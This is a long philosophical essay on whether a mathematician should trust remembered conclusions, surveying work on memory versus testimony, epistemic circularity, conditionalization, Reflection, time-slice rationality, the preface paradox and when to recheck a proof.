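Brian Weatherson distinguishes memory from testimony differently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a memory that p is evidence for p itself, whereas someone's statement that p is evidence about what they said. This difference would remain even if the mathematician lost the proof. But she can still ask how often her apparent memories of lemmas are correct, and if they are often wrong, she should trust them less, as she would with any witness.

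### Otto's notebook

Barnett's distinction between diaries and memory depends on where the mind ends. Andy Clark and David Chalmers argued in 1998 that a notebook can be part of someone's mind if they use it the way other people use memory. In Barnett's version of their example, Otto has chronic memory loss. On Monday someone he trusts tells him that the Museum of Modern Art is on 53rd Street, and he writes down the address and who told him. By Tuesday he has forgotten both. On Wednesday he looks up the address but not the source. Clark and Chalmers would say that Otto believed on Tuesday that the museum was on 53rd Street, because the note did for him what a stored belief does for other people.

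If they are right, Otto's reason on Tuesday can't be that the notebook gives that address, since he hasn't yet looked. The natural answer is that a trusted person told him. Barnett doubts that the notebook really works like a stored belief, but he accepts that if Otto's mind extends to his notebook, then reading it is like remembering and not like hearing testimony. Michaelian objects that human memory does not work like a notebook, which only preserves what people write in it.

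Even if the mathematician used her notebook exactly as Otto uses his, she could get from it only the reasons she had written down. If she had written out the proof, she might count as still having it while the notebook was closed. If she had written only "Lemma 12 holds", the notebook would add that belief to hers without adding any reason for it.

### Treating the two alike

According to Barnett, most philosophers who have written about both memory and testimony treat them alike, though in different ways. Burge applies his Acceptance Principle to testimony and says that memory, too, passes on an earlier warrant. David Owens argues from memory to testimony. If the reasons I had last year can justify me now, my informant's reasons can justify me as well. Owens would therefore say that good reasons, and not just a reliable source, support believing Sherlock, even if the hearer can't access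 those reasons. He grants that there is also a "dimension of rationality" on which the hearer's own position determines whether the belief is rational. That concession narrows his dispute with Barnett and leaves the mathematician without advice, because she can only act on the reasons she has.

Lackey sees a different likeness between memory and testimony, which is that either can give someone knowledge the source lacked. Her example for testimony is a creationist teacher who tells her pupils that humans descended from other hominids. The teacher doesn't believe this, so she doesn't know it, but Lackey holds that her pupils can. Lackey's case of Nora was meant to show much the same about an earlier and a later self. Barnett also counts Christensen and Kornblith among those who treat memory and testimony alike, but they asked whether beliefs from these sources can be a priori. A likeness in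 that respect doesn't settle how far a hearer's justification depends on the speaker's reasons.

Longworth (2021), in *Preserving Reasons*, finds a gap in the argument from Two Sources. Barnett assumes that if your evidence about the two men is evenly balanced, your reasons are too. But accepting what Sherlock says may give you Sherlock's own reasons, and then your reasons would no longer be balanced. One objection is that a reason for believing something must be available before you believe it, and you get these reasons only when you form the belief. Longworth denies that all reasons must meet this condition, though he thinks that testimony and memory preserve reasons in different ways. If his proposal extended to notebooks, reading "Lemma 12 holds" could give the mathematician back the reasons she had in the morning. But those reasons couldn't help her decide whether to accept the line,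 because she would have them only after accepting it.

### Who vouches for the witness

The witness model requires evidence about the witness, and most of the mathematician's evidence about herself comes from memory. If someone asks why she trusts her memory of what her colleagues found when they checked her lemmas, she can cite other times her memory was accurate, but she relies on memory for those too.

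Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability uses premises from that same source. He works mainly with sense perception and thinks it plausible that memory is basic as well. The simplest argument for memory's reliability lists past successes: I remembered that the shop closed at six, and it did; I remembered where I had left the keys, and they were there. "Memory is reliable" isn't one of the premises, so the argument isn't circular in the way that "p, therefore p" is. But anyone who accepts the premises is already trusting memory in practice, which Alston calls epistemic circularity.

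Alston argues that remembered successes can nevertheless justify the conclusion that memory is reliable. He supposes that people are justified in believing what they remember as long as they have no strong reason to doubt it, and that they don't first need to be justified in believing that memory is reliable. Their beliefs about the remembered successes are then already justified and can support the conclusion. He defends this supposition by arguing that if people did need that further belief, they would by the same reasoning need another, that memory combined with the first belief is reliable, and so on without end. If the demand for further beliefs has to stop somewhere, it may as well stop before the first one.

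A strict witness theorist can't use this defence. On the diary model, people need a prior justification for trusting their memory before they may believe what they seem to remember. The list of successes can't provide that justification, because using the list already relies on memory. The model therefore needs a default entitlement to trust memory, which Barnett's description of the model allows. But then at least part of the witness's credibility doesn't come from her record.

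Alston concedes to the sceptic that the argument can't rationally persuade someone who doesn't trust memory at all, since that person won't accept the premises. He also concedes that no one can obtain what he calls "full reflective assurance", which would mean showing that each belief used in the defence is justified, and then doing the same for every belief used to show that. Before long the person has to assume that they are justified in thinking memory reliable, which is what they were trying to show. The same is true for every belief that rests on memory. Alston holds that people can be justified without being able to complete such a demonstration.

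His defence also shows less than it may seem to. If the mathematician tested each entry in her notebook by asking whether she remembered it as true, she might give herself a perfect score however bad her memory was. Her colleagues' check was a real test because they could have found many more mistakes than they did. She relies on memory to know the result of their check, but she doesn't have to assume that her lemmas are usually right. So she can find out how reliable she is about lemmas while taking memory in general for granted, but she can't find out how reliable memory in general is that way.

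Bertrand Russell gave the extreme version of the worry in 1921, when he pointed out that the world might have begun five minutes ago, complete with people who seem to remember an earlier past. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives Don Locke's reply to anyone who argues that memory is unreliable. They would presumably have to cite its past failures, which would itself rely on memory. This makes the attack as circular as the defence, but it doesn't show that memory is reliable.

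### Trust without evidence

Some philosophers accept that the circle can't be broken and ask what is reasonable anyway. Foley (2009), in *Conclusion*, the last chapter of a book on intellectual trust, blames the neglect of the subject largely on classical foundationalists, who wanted a guarantee that our beliefs are generally accurate, which would make basic trust in our own faculties unnecessary. Foley says their project has failed and that we have no assurances that don't beg the question. He concedes the sceptic's main premise but doesn't accept that we need a guarantee before we can inquire.

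Foley has also argued that people who rationally trust their own faculties must trust other people to some degree. *Epistemic trust in oneself and others* rejects this, arguing that only observation can show which people deserve trust and in what circumstances. An earlier self falls somewhere between oneself and another person. If the mathematician trusts her reasoning this afternoon, she could hardly dismiss this morning's without a reason, since the same training and abilities produced both. But if she was ill this morning, or wrote the note as a first-year student, her reliability was different then, and she needs evidence about her earlier self.

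Crispin Wright gives a more exact account of default trust in *Warrant for Nothing (and Foundations for Free)?* (2004). A presupposition of an inquiry is something a person couldn't doubt without also doubting that the inquiry was worth carrying out. Wright holds that we are entitled to trust a presupposition if we have no sufficient reason to think it false and any attempt to justify it would rest on others that were no more secure. The general reliability of memory seems to qualify, since nobody could check a long proof without relying on it. Unlike Burge's entitlement, Wright's doesn't require the competence to be reliable in fact. He concedes that we have no evidence for such presuppositions, and claims only that relying on them can still be rational. A critic can fairly reply that needing to rely on something doesn't make it more likely to be true.

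Default trust also doesn't establish how reliable a particular witness is. It may allow the mathematician to rely on her memory of what her colleagues found, but she needs checks like theirs to learn whether she passes one false lemma in twenty or one in a thousand. For a lemma with a prior of 0.01, the credence is 0.16 at the first rate and 0.91 at the second.

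## Consistency of belief over time

On the witness model, the mathematician's certainty about Lemma 12 this morning is one piece of evidence for her to weigh with the rest this afternoon. Many philosophers who study credences think it constrains her beliefs more directly, because a rational person's credences must fit her earlier ones. If they are right, she could be required to keep believing the lemma just because she believed it this morning and has learned nothing relevant since.

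### Conditionalization

The usual rule for fitting new credences to old ones is conditionalization. When someone learns E and nothing more, her new credence in H should equal her old credence in H given E. If P₀ stands for her credences before and P₁ for her credences afterwards,

P₁(H) = P₀(H | E) = P₀(H and E) / P₀(E).

Suppose that on Monday evening a reasoner is 50 percent confident that the barometer will fall overnight, and 30 percent confident both that it will fall and that it will rain on Tuesday. Her credence in rain given a fall is 0.3 / 0.5, or 0.6. If she finds in the morning that the barometer has fallen, she should be 60 percent confident of rain.

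The rule changes her credences only when she learns something. If she learns nothing relevant between nine o'clock and three, she should be exactly as sure of Lemma 12 at three as she was at nine, even if she can no longer recall the proof.

David Lewis and Paul Teller defended the rule with a Dutch book, which is a set of bets that each look fair to the person accepting them but together guarantee her a loss. Suppose she breaks the rule as follows. On Monday, her credence in rain given that the barometer falls is 0.6, but if it does fall, her credence in rain will become 0.4. A bookmaker who knows this sells her two tickets on Monday. One costs 60 cents and pays a dollar if it rains, with a refund if the barometer doesn't fall. The other costs 10 cents and pays 20 cents if the barometer falls. Both prices are fair by her own credences. If the barometer falls, the bookmaker returns on Tuesday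 and offers to buy back the rain ticket for 40 cents, which she now thinks is fair.

| | Rain ticket | Barometer ticket | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barometer falls | buys for 60 cents, sells for 40 | pays 10 cents, collects 20 | loses 10 cents |
| Barometer doesn't fall | gets a full refund | pays 10 cents, collects nothing | loses 10 cents |

The bookmaker needs to know how she will change her mind, but nothing about the weather. If she were going to end up above 0.6 instead, he could take the other side of each bet. Her sure loss is her credence in E multiplied by the gap between the two credences in H, here 0.5 × 0.2.

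Few people meet such a bookmaker, but defenders of the argument use the loss to show that her credences don't fit together, since she puts two prices on the same bet in the same circumstances. According to *Distorted Reflection* (Briggs 2009), the argument assumes that the things she might learn exclude one another and cover every possibility, and that she cannot be mistaken about what she has learned. Isaac Levi and Patrick Maher objected that she would foresee the loss and refuse Monday's bets, though Briggs thinks Brian Skyrms has answered them.

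### Deferring to a later self

In 1984 van Fraassen argued that the same reasoning supports his Reflection principle. For a single proposition A, it says

P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r.

It follows that a person's present credence should be the average of the credences she might have later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. If she thinks she is equally likely to end up at 0.8 or at 0.2, she should be at 0.5 now. This is often good advice. Hedden, in *Time-Slice Rationality*, gives the example of blood test results in an envelope on your desk. If someone tells you that reading them will make you optimistic about your health, you should be optimistic already.

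Van Fraassen's argument uses the same bookmaker's bets, but E is now the proposition that on Tuesday her credence in rain will be 0.4. If she is 50 percent confident of E, and 60 percent confident of rain given E, she loses 10 cents on the bets whatever happens.

But in some cases nobody should follow the principle. In David Christensen's example, someone is about to take a drug, LSQ, that will make her 99 percent confident that she can fly by flapping her arms. Reflection requires her to be that confident now. In William Talbott's example, a diner eating spaghetti expects to forget this dinner and to remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten. Reflection requires her to be 10 percent confident now that she is eating spaghetti, although she can see it on her plate.

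The bookmaker can still make money from the diner. Tonight she would pay almost a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if she is eating spaghetti tonight, and later she would sell it for 10 cents. The mathematician could lose money too. In the morning she would pay a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if Lemma 12 is true, and if she is only 98 percent confident once she has forgotten the proof, she would sell it for 98 cents. She loses the two cents because she forgot the proof, and the loss doesn't show that she reasoned badly at either time.

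Van Fraassen (1995) replied to critics whose cases mainly resembled that of Ulysses, who foresaw that the Sirens' song would derange him. His reply does not rely on Dutch books. In it he generalises the Reflection principle and argues that anyone who accepts conditionalization must accept Reflection. Briggs reports Jonathan Weisberg's objection that this argument confuses the opinions a person might actually come to hold with the ones she thinks she might come to hold.

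### The road to Shangri-La

Frank Arntzenius's 2003 case is stranger, because the traveller forgets nothing. The guardians of Shangri-La toss a fair coin to decide her route there. If it lands heads, she goes by the mountains and keeps her memories. If it lands tails, she goes by the sea, and when she arrives the guardians replace her memories of the sea with memories of the mountains. She knows all this in advance. The coin lands heads, and she walks through the mountains.

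On the path she is certain that she is in the mountains. Arntzenius thinks that she should be only 50 percent confident of it once she arrives, and many philosophers agree. She would have had the same apparent memories whichever way the coin landed, so they tell her nothing about the route. By Bayes' theorem,

P(mountains | memories) = (1 × 0.5) / (1 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.5) = 0.5.

If that is right, she breaks both rules. While she is certain that she is in the mountains, she knows that she will later be only 50 percent confident that she was there, which violates Reflection. When she arrives, she learns nothing new about her route, so conditionalization requires her to stay certain. She can no longer rule out that someone tampered with her memory, even though nobody did. A mathematician would be in much the same position if she knew that her office-mate had tossed a coin to decide whether to write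 false lemmas in her notebook.

Hedden points out that conditionalization also handles ordinary forgetting badly. Someone who is certain at breakfast that she is eating cereal would have to stay certain for the rest of her life that she ate it, unless she learned something relevant. The rule assumes that evidence only accumulates. Its defenders could say that it applies only to learning, but then they need another rule for forgetting.

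Conditionalization can also make beliefs too hard to give up. A proposition with probability 1 keeps that probability after conditionalizing on anything that had nonzero probability. Hedden describes Weisberg's example of a person who sees a red jellybean, becomes certain that it is red and then learns that she is colour-blind. Her confidence should fall, but the rule keeps it at 1. Similarly, if the mathematician conditionalized on Lemma 12 this morning as something she had learned for certain, no news about Lemma 9 could lower her confidence in it.

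### Briggs's repair

Briggs keeps a qualified version of Reflection, in which a person should defer to her later credences if she is certain that she will reach them by conditionalizing on true evidence. None of the drug-taker, the diner and the traveller can be certain of this, so the qualified principle doesn't apply to them.

Hardly anyone else can be completely certain of it either, so Briggs adds a second principle with a correction term:

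P₀(A | P₁(A) = r) = r − D.

D is the amount by which she expects a later credence of r to exceed what her evidence will then support. Suppose you are 90 percent confident that Persi, a magician, knows how a coin landed, and you expect to believe whatever he tells you. If he says heads, there is a 90 percent chance that he knows and a 5 percent chance that he has guessed correctly. Your later credence in heads will be 1 when it should be 0.95, so D is 0.05. Supposing that you will become certain of heads, you should now be 95 percent confident of it. In the case of the flying drug, D cancels the whole effect, so learning that you will believe you can fly should not change your present credence that you can.

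The corrected principle follows from the probability calculus, so it is hard to dispute. But it doesn't determine how large D is, which is usually what a person needs to know in practice.

Briggs also distinguishes incoherence from self-doubt to explain why van Fraassen's Dutch book doesn't establish the unqualified principle. It is incoherent to believe both A and not-A, because they can't both be true, but it is coherent to believe that you hold contradictory beliefs, since you might. Someone who breaks conditionalization has incoherent credences over time, so her bets lose in every possible situation. Someone who breaks Reflection only suspects that her credences will become incoherent. Her bets lose given the credences she will in fact have, but they could have made money if her later credences had been different. Her self-doubt is reasonable if, for example, she is about to take the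 drug.

This defence of conditionalization is disputed. *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books* (Rescorla 2016) describes how some authors find Reflection so implausible that they think something must be wrong with Dutch books over time in general. *Diachronic Dutch Books* discusses whether that distrust should extend to Lewis's argument, and says that many of Briggs's counterexamples need adjusting before they work against Reflection. Christensen doubts that credences held at different times need to cohere at all. If I believed A yesterday and believe not-A today, that may be no worse than two people disagreeing. Briggs answers that inference and planning would be impossible if a person's earlier and later selves cohered no better than strangers do.

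### Deferring to an earlier self

Reflection tells people to defer to their later selves because people usually gain evidence as time passes. For changes like forgetting, Spohn adds his backward-looking rule, but Hedden proposes a single principle that ignores the direction of time. You should defer to anyone you believe to have strictly more evidence than you and to evaluate it rationally:

P_you(H | the expert's credence in H is n) = n.

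The expert whose beliefs you adopt can be a weather forecaster, your later self or your earlier self. For example, if you think that ten years ago you believed you were eating cereal, you should now believe that you were eating cereal then.

Taken literally, the condition is too strict for earlier selves. By the afternoon the mathematician knows what she had for lunch, so her morning self didn't have strictly more evidence than she has now. Presumably only evidence that bears on the lemma matters. She may defer to her morning self if that self had at least the relevant evidence she has now and reasoned well from it. If she hears at lunch that Lemma 9 is false, the first requirement fails, because the news may be relevant. She can never be certain that she reasoned well, but she can correct for possible mistakes as Briggs does. If she was certain this morning, and 2 percent of the lemmas she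 has been certain of were wrong, D is 0.02 and her credence should be 0.98, leaving aside how surprising the lemma is.

A reasoner also has to know what her earlier self thought. The traveller in Shangri-La would defer to what she believed on the path, but she has only apparent memories of it, which the guardians might have planted. She could find out from a letter that she wrote on the path and that the guardians couldn't alter.

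Two earlier selves could also disagree, and she can't match both. Hedden argues that if she regards two people as experts, she can't rationally be certain that their credences differ. Each expert would know everything she knows, including the other's opinion. Robert Aumann proved that rational people who start from the same probabilities cannot disagree when their opinions are common knowledge. Earlier selves seldom meet that condition. Suppose her notes show that she was 90 percent confident of a conjecture on Monday and 40 percent confident on Tuesday. On Monday she didn't know what she would think on Tuesday, so Monday's self no longer counts as an expert. If on Tuesday she still had everything she knew on Monday, and reasoned well from it, she should go by Tuesday's note.

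### Time-slice rationality

Hedden's principle is part of a larger theory, time-slice rationality, which rejects both conditionalization and Reflection. A time-slice is a person as she is at one moment. According to Hedden, the attitudes a person ought to have at a given moment don't depend directly on her attitudes at other moments. He also holds that her beliefs about her own past or future attitudes should play the same role as her beliefs about anyone else's. Sarah Moss holds the related view that a person updates her beliefs much as she would if an earlier self were communicating with her.

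Hedden argues that any two people with exactly the same evidence must agree, and that the same rule explains why a person must agree with their earlier self. His example is Fickle Frank, a physicist who switches between interpretations of quantum mechanics at breakfast, mid-morning, lunch and tea, without learning anything new. Frank seems irrational, while a conference full of physicists who each hold a different interpretation does not. This may seem to show that people must agree with themselves in a way that they needn't agree with others. Hedden's explanation is that Frank has the same evidence all day, while the physicists at the conference have different evidence.

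One of Hedden's arguments uses a teleporter that scans a woman in New York, destroys her body and builds exact copies in Los Angeles and San Francisco. Philosophers disagree about whether either copy is the same person. Whichever view is right, when the woman in Los Angeles learns something new, she should believe what her evidence supports. But conditionalization ties her credences to the original woman's only if they are the same person, so it makes what she should believe about physics, for example, depend on the metaphysics of identity. Hedden's other argument relies on a mild internalism. What it makes sense for someone to believe depends on her perspective, which includes only her present mental state.

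Hedden sees the Dutch book as a prisoner's dilemma between a person's Monday self and Tuesday self. Monday's self does well by her own beliefs if she buys the tickets, whatever Tuesday's self does, and Tuesday's self does well by hers if she sells. Both would be better off if neither dealt with the bookmaker. Two people with different opinions about the weather could together lose 10 cents in the same way without either being irrational. Hedden says that treating one person's selves differently from two people assumes the point in dispute.

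Instead of conditionalization, Hedden proposes that there is a single rational starting probability function, P, and that a person's credence in H at any moment should be P(H | E), where E is all her evidence at that moment. If she only gains evidence, this gives the same results as conditionalization. If she loses evidence, her credences should change accordingly. Under this rule, the traveller's credence should be 50 percent, and the person who ate cereal may become unsure.

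The proposal depends on uniqueness, the claim that a given body of evidence supports exactly one rational set of opinions. Without it, Frank might have several permissible views to choose from, and no rule about a single moment would forbid him from switching between them. Critics say that reasonable jurors can disagree after hearing the same case. Hedden answers that jurors differ in background knowledge, and that someone can fall short of ideal rationality without being unreasonable. For people who reject uniqueness, he suggests a fallback rule that it is irrational to be *disposed*, at any moment, to drop one's opinions for others. He admits that this rule would still allow some dramatic changes, since people don't always act on their dispositions.

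Hedden accepts another awkward consequence. Suppose a person's racial bias makes him forget all the evidence against something he wants to be true, and the bias later disappears. Hedden says the person's resulting belief is rational, though unfortunate, because his remaining evidence supports it. McGrath reaches a similar verdict about the person who has forgotten that a six-year-old told him about Hannibal.

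A time-slice theorist holds that whether the mathematician is justified in believing Lemma 12 this afternoon depends only on what she has to go on now, which is an apparent memory, perhaps a note, and what she knows about her track record. Her certainty this morning matters only through that evidence. A note saying "Lemma 12 holds" from a colleague with the same track record, written after the same amount of work, would be equally good evidence as her own.

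Hedden's formula and conditionalization both fail for the lemma itself, because standard probability theory makes every mathematical truth certain, proved or not. Credences about unproved mathematics need a different theory. But both rules can be applied to related empirical questions, such as whether her colleagues would accept the proof she wrote this morning.

### The case for norms that bind over time

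Some critics of the time-slice view start from the fact that reasoning takes time. Abelard Podgorski argues that a process such as working through a proof can be rational or irrational, and that the norms for it must cover more than one moment. In *Mental Processes and Synchronicity*, Hedden concedes that there may be requirements on reasoning, but holds that they would derive from more basic requirements about single moments. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one norm over time, which is to fill in the details of one's partial plans. A mathematician who sketches a proof and never works out its steps would break this norm.

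Jennifer Carr argues more generally in *Don't Stop Believing* (2015) that some norms of rational belief are fundamentally about change over time, though she agrees that conditionalization needs a replacement. Suppose the mathematician dropped Lemma 12 after lunch for no reason, while she still remembered the proof. Hedden could say she went wrong because her belief no longer matched her evidence. On a view like Carr's, the way the mathematician changed her mind could itself be a fault.

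Weatherson (2015), in *Memory, Belief and Time*, focuses on what counts as evidence. He knows that the Chicago White Sox won the 2005 World Series, but he doesn't remember learning it. On his view, the fact that they won has been part of his evidence since 2005, and he doesn't have to infer it from now seeming to remember it. He therefore agrees with Barnett that remembering is unlike hearing testimony, though he thinks a time-slice theorist can escape Barnett's main argument. As long as a person still has her original reasons, the fact that she once drew a conclusion from them doesn't strengthen them.

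Weatherson himself argues from a new version of Shangri-La. Before setting out, each traveller must eat toast with either Vegemite or Marmite. Sati has long preferred Vegemite, so she chooses that and goes by the mountains without a coin toss. Joe chooses Marmite, which the priests dislike, so they toss a coin, which sends him by the sea. When he arrives, they give him false memories of always preferring Vegemite, choosing it and walking through the mountains. An attendant then tells Sati all this. Weatherson says she still knows she came by the mountains, and that Joe shouldn't be very confident that he did. But their apparent memories are alike, so on a time-slice theory they seem to have the same evidence.

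The original traveller had a positive reason to distrust her memory, because she knew that a coin toss had decided whether it would be falsified. Sati would have such a reason only if she had grown up liking Marmite, and she remembers that she didn't. This seems right about Sati, but Joe is a harder case, because he has no sign that anything is wrong and it is difficult to say what he ought to believe instead. A time-slice theorist can also accept Weatherson's verdict on both of them. Hedden says that his theory is compatible with Timothy Williamson's view that knowing is a mental state and that a person's evidence is whatever she knows. If Williamson is right, Sati and Joe are in different mental states now, since she knows how she came and he doesn't. Much of the dispute is then about what a present mental state includes.

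Weatherson's closest case to Lemma 12 is Tamati, who uses a remembered theorem of Fermat's in a proof. Like Burge, Weatherson wants the result to be a priori, so he denies that Tamati relies on a premise about what he seems to remember. He also objects to views like the diary model, on which an apparent memory supports a belief only with evidence that one is reliable. On such a view, Tamati would have to reason about his own reliability to recover the theorem, and that reasoning would require non-trivial mathematics that he would also have to remember. This is less of a problem for the mathematician, who needs only simple arithmetic to work out her success rate.

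Weatherson's view implies that if a mathematician proved Lemma 12 correctly this morning and came to know it, the lemma itself is part of her evidence this afternoon. If her proof contained a mistake, she never knew the lemma, so she doesn't have that evidence. Weatherson discusses a double of himself who read on a hacked browser that the Astros won in 2005 and has since forgotten where he read it. The double's only remaining evidence seems to be his apparent memory, and Weatherson isn't happy with that answer. His view also implies that two mathematicians who feel equally sure all afternoon can have very different evidence without being able to tell whose is better.

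Weatherson suggests that the mathematician's knowledge from the morning remains evidence later in the day only if she has since received no significant evidence against it and no good reason to distrust her memory. He admits that the first condition leads to a puzzle, which he takes from Maria Lasonen-Aarnio. Suppose the mathematician hears three separate hints that something is wrong with Lemma 12. None is significant by itself, but together they would be enough to make her give up the lemma. When she hears the first, she still knows the lemma, so she can infer that the hint is misleading and ignore it. She can do the same with the second and the third. She would then keep a belief that she would have given up if she had heard all three hints at once.

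## When an earlier conclusion should be checked again

Doubts too small to matter one at a time can also add up across many conclusions. Suppose each step in a 100-step argument has a 0.99 chance of being right, and errors in different steps are independent. The chance that every step so far is right falls to one half after about 69 steps and to about 0.37 after all 100. At the mathematician's rate of 98 percent, a theorem that uses 35 lemmas is slightly more likely than not to depend on a false one.

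These figures assume that mistakes are independent. If her mistakes cluster on days when she is tired, more of her long arguments will be free of them than the calculation predicts, and the rest will contain several each. In the extreme case, where all 100 steps are right or wrong together, the chance that every step is right is 0.99. So she needs to know more than her error rate per step to work out how far to trust a long argument.

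### The preface paradox

David Makinson described a related puzzle in 1965. An author has researched and believes every statement in a book, but writes in the preface that the book no doubt contains errors. Both attitudes seem reasonable, yet the author's beliefs can't all be true. The mathematician is in the same position if her notebook contains 200 lemmas that nobody else has checked. She has good reason to believe each one, but she should expect about four to be false, and if her mistakes are independent, the chance that all 200 are true is under 2 percent.

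The paradox depends on the principle that anyone who may rationally believe two things may also believe both together. Applied repeatedly, it would let her believe that the whole notebook is correct. Many philosophers therefore reject the principle. Credences help explain why, since she can consistently have a credence of 0.98 in each lemma and 0.02 in all of them together. But if she rejects the principle, she can't infer that a theorem is well supported just because each of the 35 lemmas behind it is. Others keep the principle and say that she shouldn't believe the lemmas outright, only think each of them very probable. On either view, her notebook contains false lemmas and she doesn't know which they are, but she could find some by checking.

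### What a check is worth

Checking takes time, so she needs a way to decide which lemmas to check. A simple rule is to check when

(chance of error) × (chance the check finds it) × (loss if wrong) > cost of the check.

Suppose she is about to build on Lemma 12 and will waste 1,000 hours if it is false. Going through the written proof takes 10 hours and would reveal a mistake nine times in ten. The check is worth 0.02 × 0.9 × 1,000 = 18 hours, so she should make it. If the proof passes, Bayes' theorem gives the remaining chance of error:

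0.02 × 0.1 / (0.02 × 0.1 + 0.98 × 1) ≈ 0.002.

A second check, independent of the first and just as good, would be worth only about 1.8 hours, so she should stop. The calculation assumes that finding the mistake saves the whole 1,000 hours and that she never judges a sound proof to be bad. If she sometimes does, false alarms add to the time that checking takes.

Whether she should check the lemma depends heavily on how she plans to use it. With the same chances and checking time, the first check is worth making only if she stands to lose more than about 556 hours. A lemma that supports a single footnote may not be worth checking, but some proofs can be checked in minutes, and those are worth checking even when much less is at stake. Checking also helps with long arguments. If all 35 lemmas behind her theorem pass a check of this quality, the chance that they are all true rises from 49 percent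 to about 93 percent.

The figure of 1.8 hours holds only if the second check can catch what the first one missed. If she only rereads the proof, she may well miss the same mistake for the same reason, such as a misunderstood definition. If she would overlook nine in ten of the remaining mistakes however often she read the proof, a second reading is worth at most 0.2 hours, or 12 minutes. After fifty readings, the chance of error would still be about 0.0018.

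Checking a conclusion by a different method can catch mistakes that the first method missed. David Hume, in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739), observes that merchants set out their accounts in a way that gives them more security than the accountant's skill alone. Woodard (2022), in *Why Double-Check?*, describes a student who solves an equation, gets x = 15, and checks the answer by putting 15 back into the original equation. In another of her examples, taken from Ian Hacking, scientists who have seen dense bodies in blood platelets with a light microscope look for them again with an electron microscope. The two instruments work by different physical processes, so they are unlikely to produce the same false image.

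### Hume's regress

Hume also thought that checking one's own judgement could, in principle, destroy every belief. He says that people can misapply the infallible rules of mathematics, so a mathematician should treat her reason as a cause that usually produces truth and set her confidence by her record. The mathematician did this when she arrived at 98 percent. But she could have misjudged her record, so Hume says that reason obliges her to add a doubt about that estimate, then about her assessment of the estimate, and so on without end. He claims that each doubt lowers her confidence a little, until "at last there remain nothing of the original probability". Millican explains in *Hume's Pivotal Argument, and His Supposed Obligation of Reason* that "nothing" here means having no opinion either way, not being certain that the lemma is false.

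Even if every doubt did lower her confidence, it wouldn't have to fall to zero. If the first doubt removed 5 percent of it, the second 2.5 percent of what was left, the third 1.25 percent, and so on, she would keep about 90 percent of it no matter how many doubts she had. Thomas Reid made this mathematical point against Hume in the eighteenth century.

Not every doubt has to lower the mathematician's confidence. Roush, Allen and Herbert (2012) point out in *Skepticism about Reasoning* that an estimate can be wrong in either direction. If she thinks her true success rate is equally likely to be 97 or 99 percent, her credence in a typical lemma should stay at 98 percent. Reid also objected that a reasoner who reviews her record and finds it as good as she thought should become more confident, not less.

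Lemma 12 can be true even if the mathematician has misjudged her own reliability. This makes it different from a message passed from person to person, which Hume may have had in mind. Such a message arrives intact only if everyone repeats it correctly, so each added person makes it less trustworthy. For the lemma, suppose a judgement at any level has a 98 percent chance of being right if the judgement assessing it is right, and a 50 percent chance if it isn't. As she adds levels, her credence in the lemma falls from 0.98 to 0.970, then to 0.966, and settles at about 0.962, so the later doubts make almost no difference.

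The result could be different with other numbers. Roush and colleagues reconstruct the regress in three ways and find that, depending on the facts of the case, her confidence could vanish, fall somewhat, rise and fall forever, or even increase. They conclude that logic alone doesn't require the loss of belief that Hume predicted.

Millican questions whether she has to start this series of doubts at all. He imagines that he has solved a quadratic equation and will lose $1,000 if his answer is wrong. If he has got 95 percent of such equations right, insurance against a mistake is worth $50 to him. If he worries about the answer, he should check it by another method, and if he worries about the 95 percent, he should go back to his records. Reviewing his estimate of his own accuracy would help only if he had evidence about how good such estimates are. If he had learned that his past estimates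 were always three points too high, for example, he should lower this one to 92 percent, but he would still have no reason to change his answer to the equation. He would almost certainly have no data beyond that level, so further doubts would be speculation.

Defenders of Hume such as Ted Morris reply that stopping at any level is arbitrary. But the mathematician has a reason to stop when another round of assessment would take more work than it could save her. Hume didn't expect anyone to lose their beliefs this way. He says that after one or two rounds the effort becomes unnatural and the later doubts lose their influence. Millican notes that Hume left the argument out of his *Enquiry* of 1748 and suggests that Hume had realized it was inadequate.

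### Checking what one knows

It is unclear whether the mathematician still knows Lemma 12 while she rechecks its proof. It would be odd to say "I know who won the election, but I'm curious who won." According to *Checking Again* (Friedman, 2019), this sounds odd because inquiring into a question involves suspending judgement about it. If so, someone who keeps checking whether the stove is off alternates between believing that it is off and having no settled view.

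Friedman accepts that people may double-check things they know, including proofs. She thinks the same evidence can sometimes justify either believing something or suspending judgement about it, but that evidence can also become too good to justify suspending judgement. For example, if you have just left the room where you were chatting with Joe, you can't reasonably be undecided about whether he is at the party. Once the evidence about the stove is that good, anyone who checks it again has an unjustified attitude, even if the check would bring new evidence. Friedman doesn't say exactly when this happens, but suggests it is close to the point where a person is fully aware of knowing the answer.

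This reason to stop differs from the one in the rule for checking, which depends on the time and other resources a check would use. I. J. Good argued in the 1960s that gathering evidence before acting can't be expected to lead to a worse decision if gathering it uses no resources. If a computer could check Lemma 12 under that condition, the mathematician would never have a practical reason to turn it off. Friedman's view allows almost the same conduct, because she objects to keeping the question open, not to receiving new evidence. The mathematician could leave the computer running and read its reports, as long as she regarded the lemma as settled.

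Woodard argues that people can check something while they continue to know it. Two students both know the answers to many of the questions in an exam. One has prepared better, finishes early and goes over her work, while the other runs out of time. It would be strange if the better student lost her knowledge for those few minutes and the other kept his. On Woodard's view, inquiry requires some openness to being wrong or to learning more, and a person can have that without giving up the belief. She also lists things that someone who already knows might want from a check:

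- certainty
- more confidence
- stronger justification
- knowledge that they know
- a belief that new evidence is less likely to upset
- protection against a kind of error that the original method could have missed

The mathematician could want any of these before she builds on Lemma 12.

A harder objection comes from a principle of Jeremy Fantl and McGrath, which says that a person knows something only if it is rational for her to act as if it were true. If the mathematician took Lemma 12 as given, the chance of error in the rule for checking would be zero and the check would be worthless. Since she should spend ten hours on the check, she apparently doesn't know the lemma. Jessica Brown's example of a surgeon suggests instead that a person can know something and still need to check it. The surgeon knows that she should remove the left kidney, but she ought to look at the chart again before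 operating. Weatherson (2024), in *Inquiry*, counts Brown's objection among the three most serious to his own theory, which holds that what a person knows depends partly on her practical interests. Woodard replies that some people, such as the scientists with the two microscopes, would want to check even if they assumed they were right. Where that reply fails, she thinks the principle may be wrong.

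The mathematician should check the lemma because she has a 2 percent chance of error and 1,000 hours at stake. She can decide this without settling whether that chance of error is compatible with knowing the lemma.

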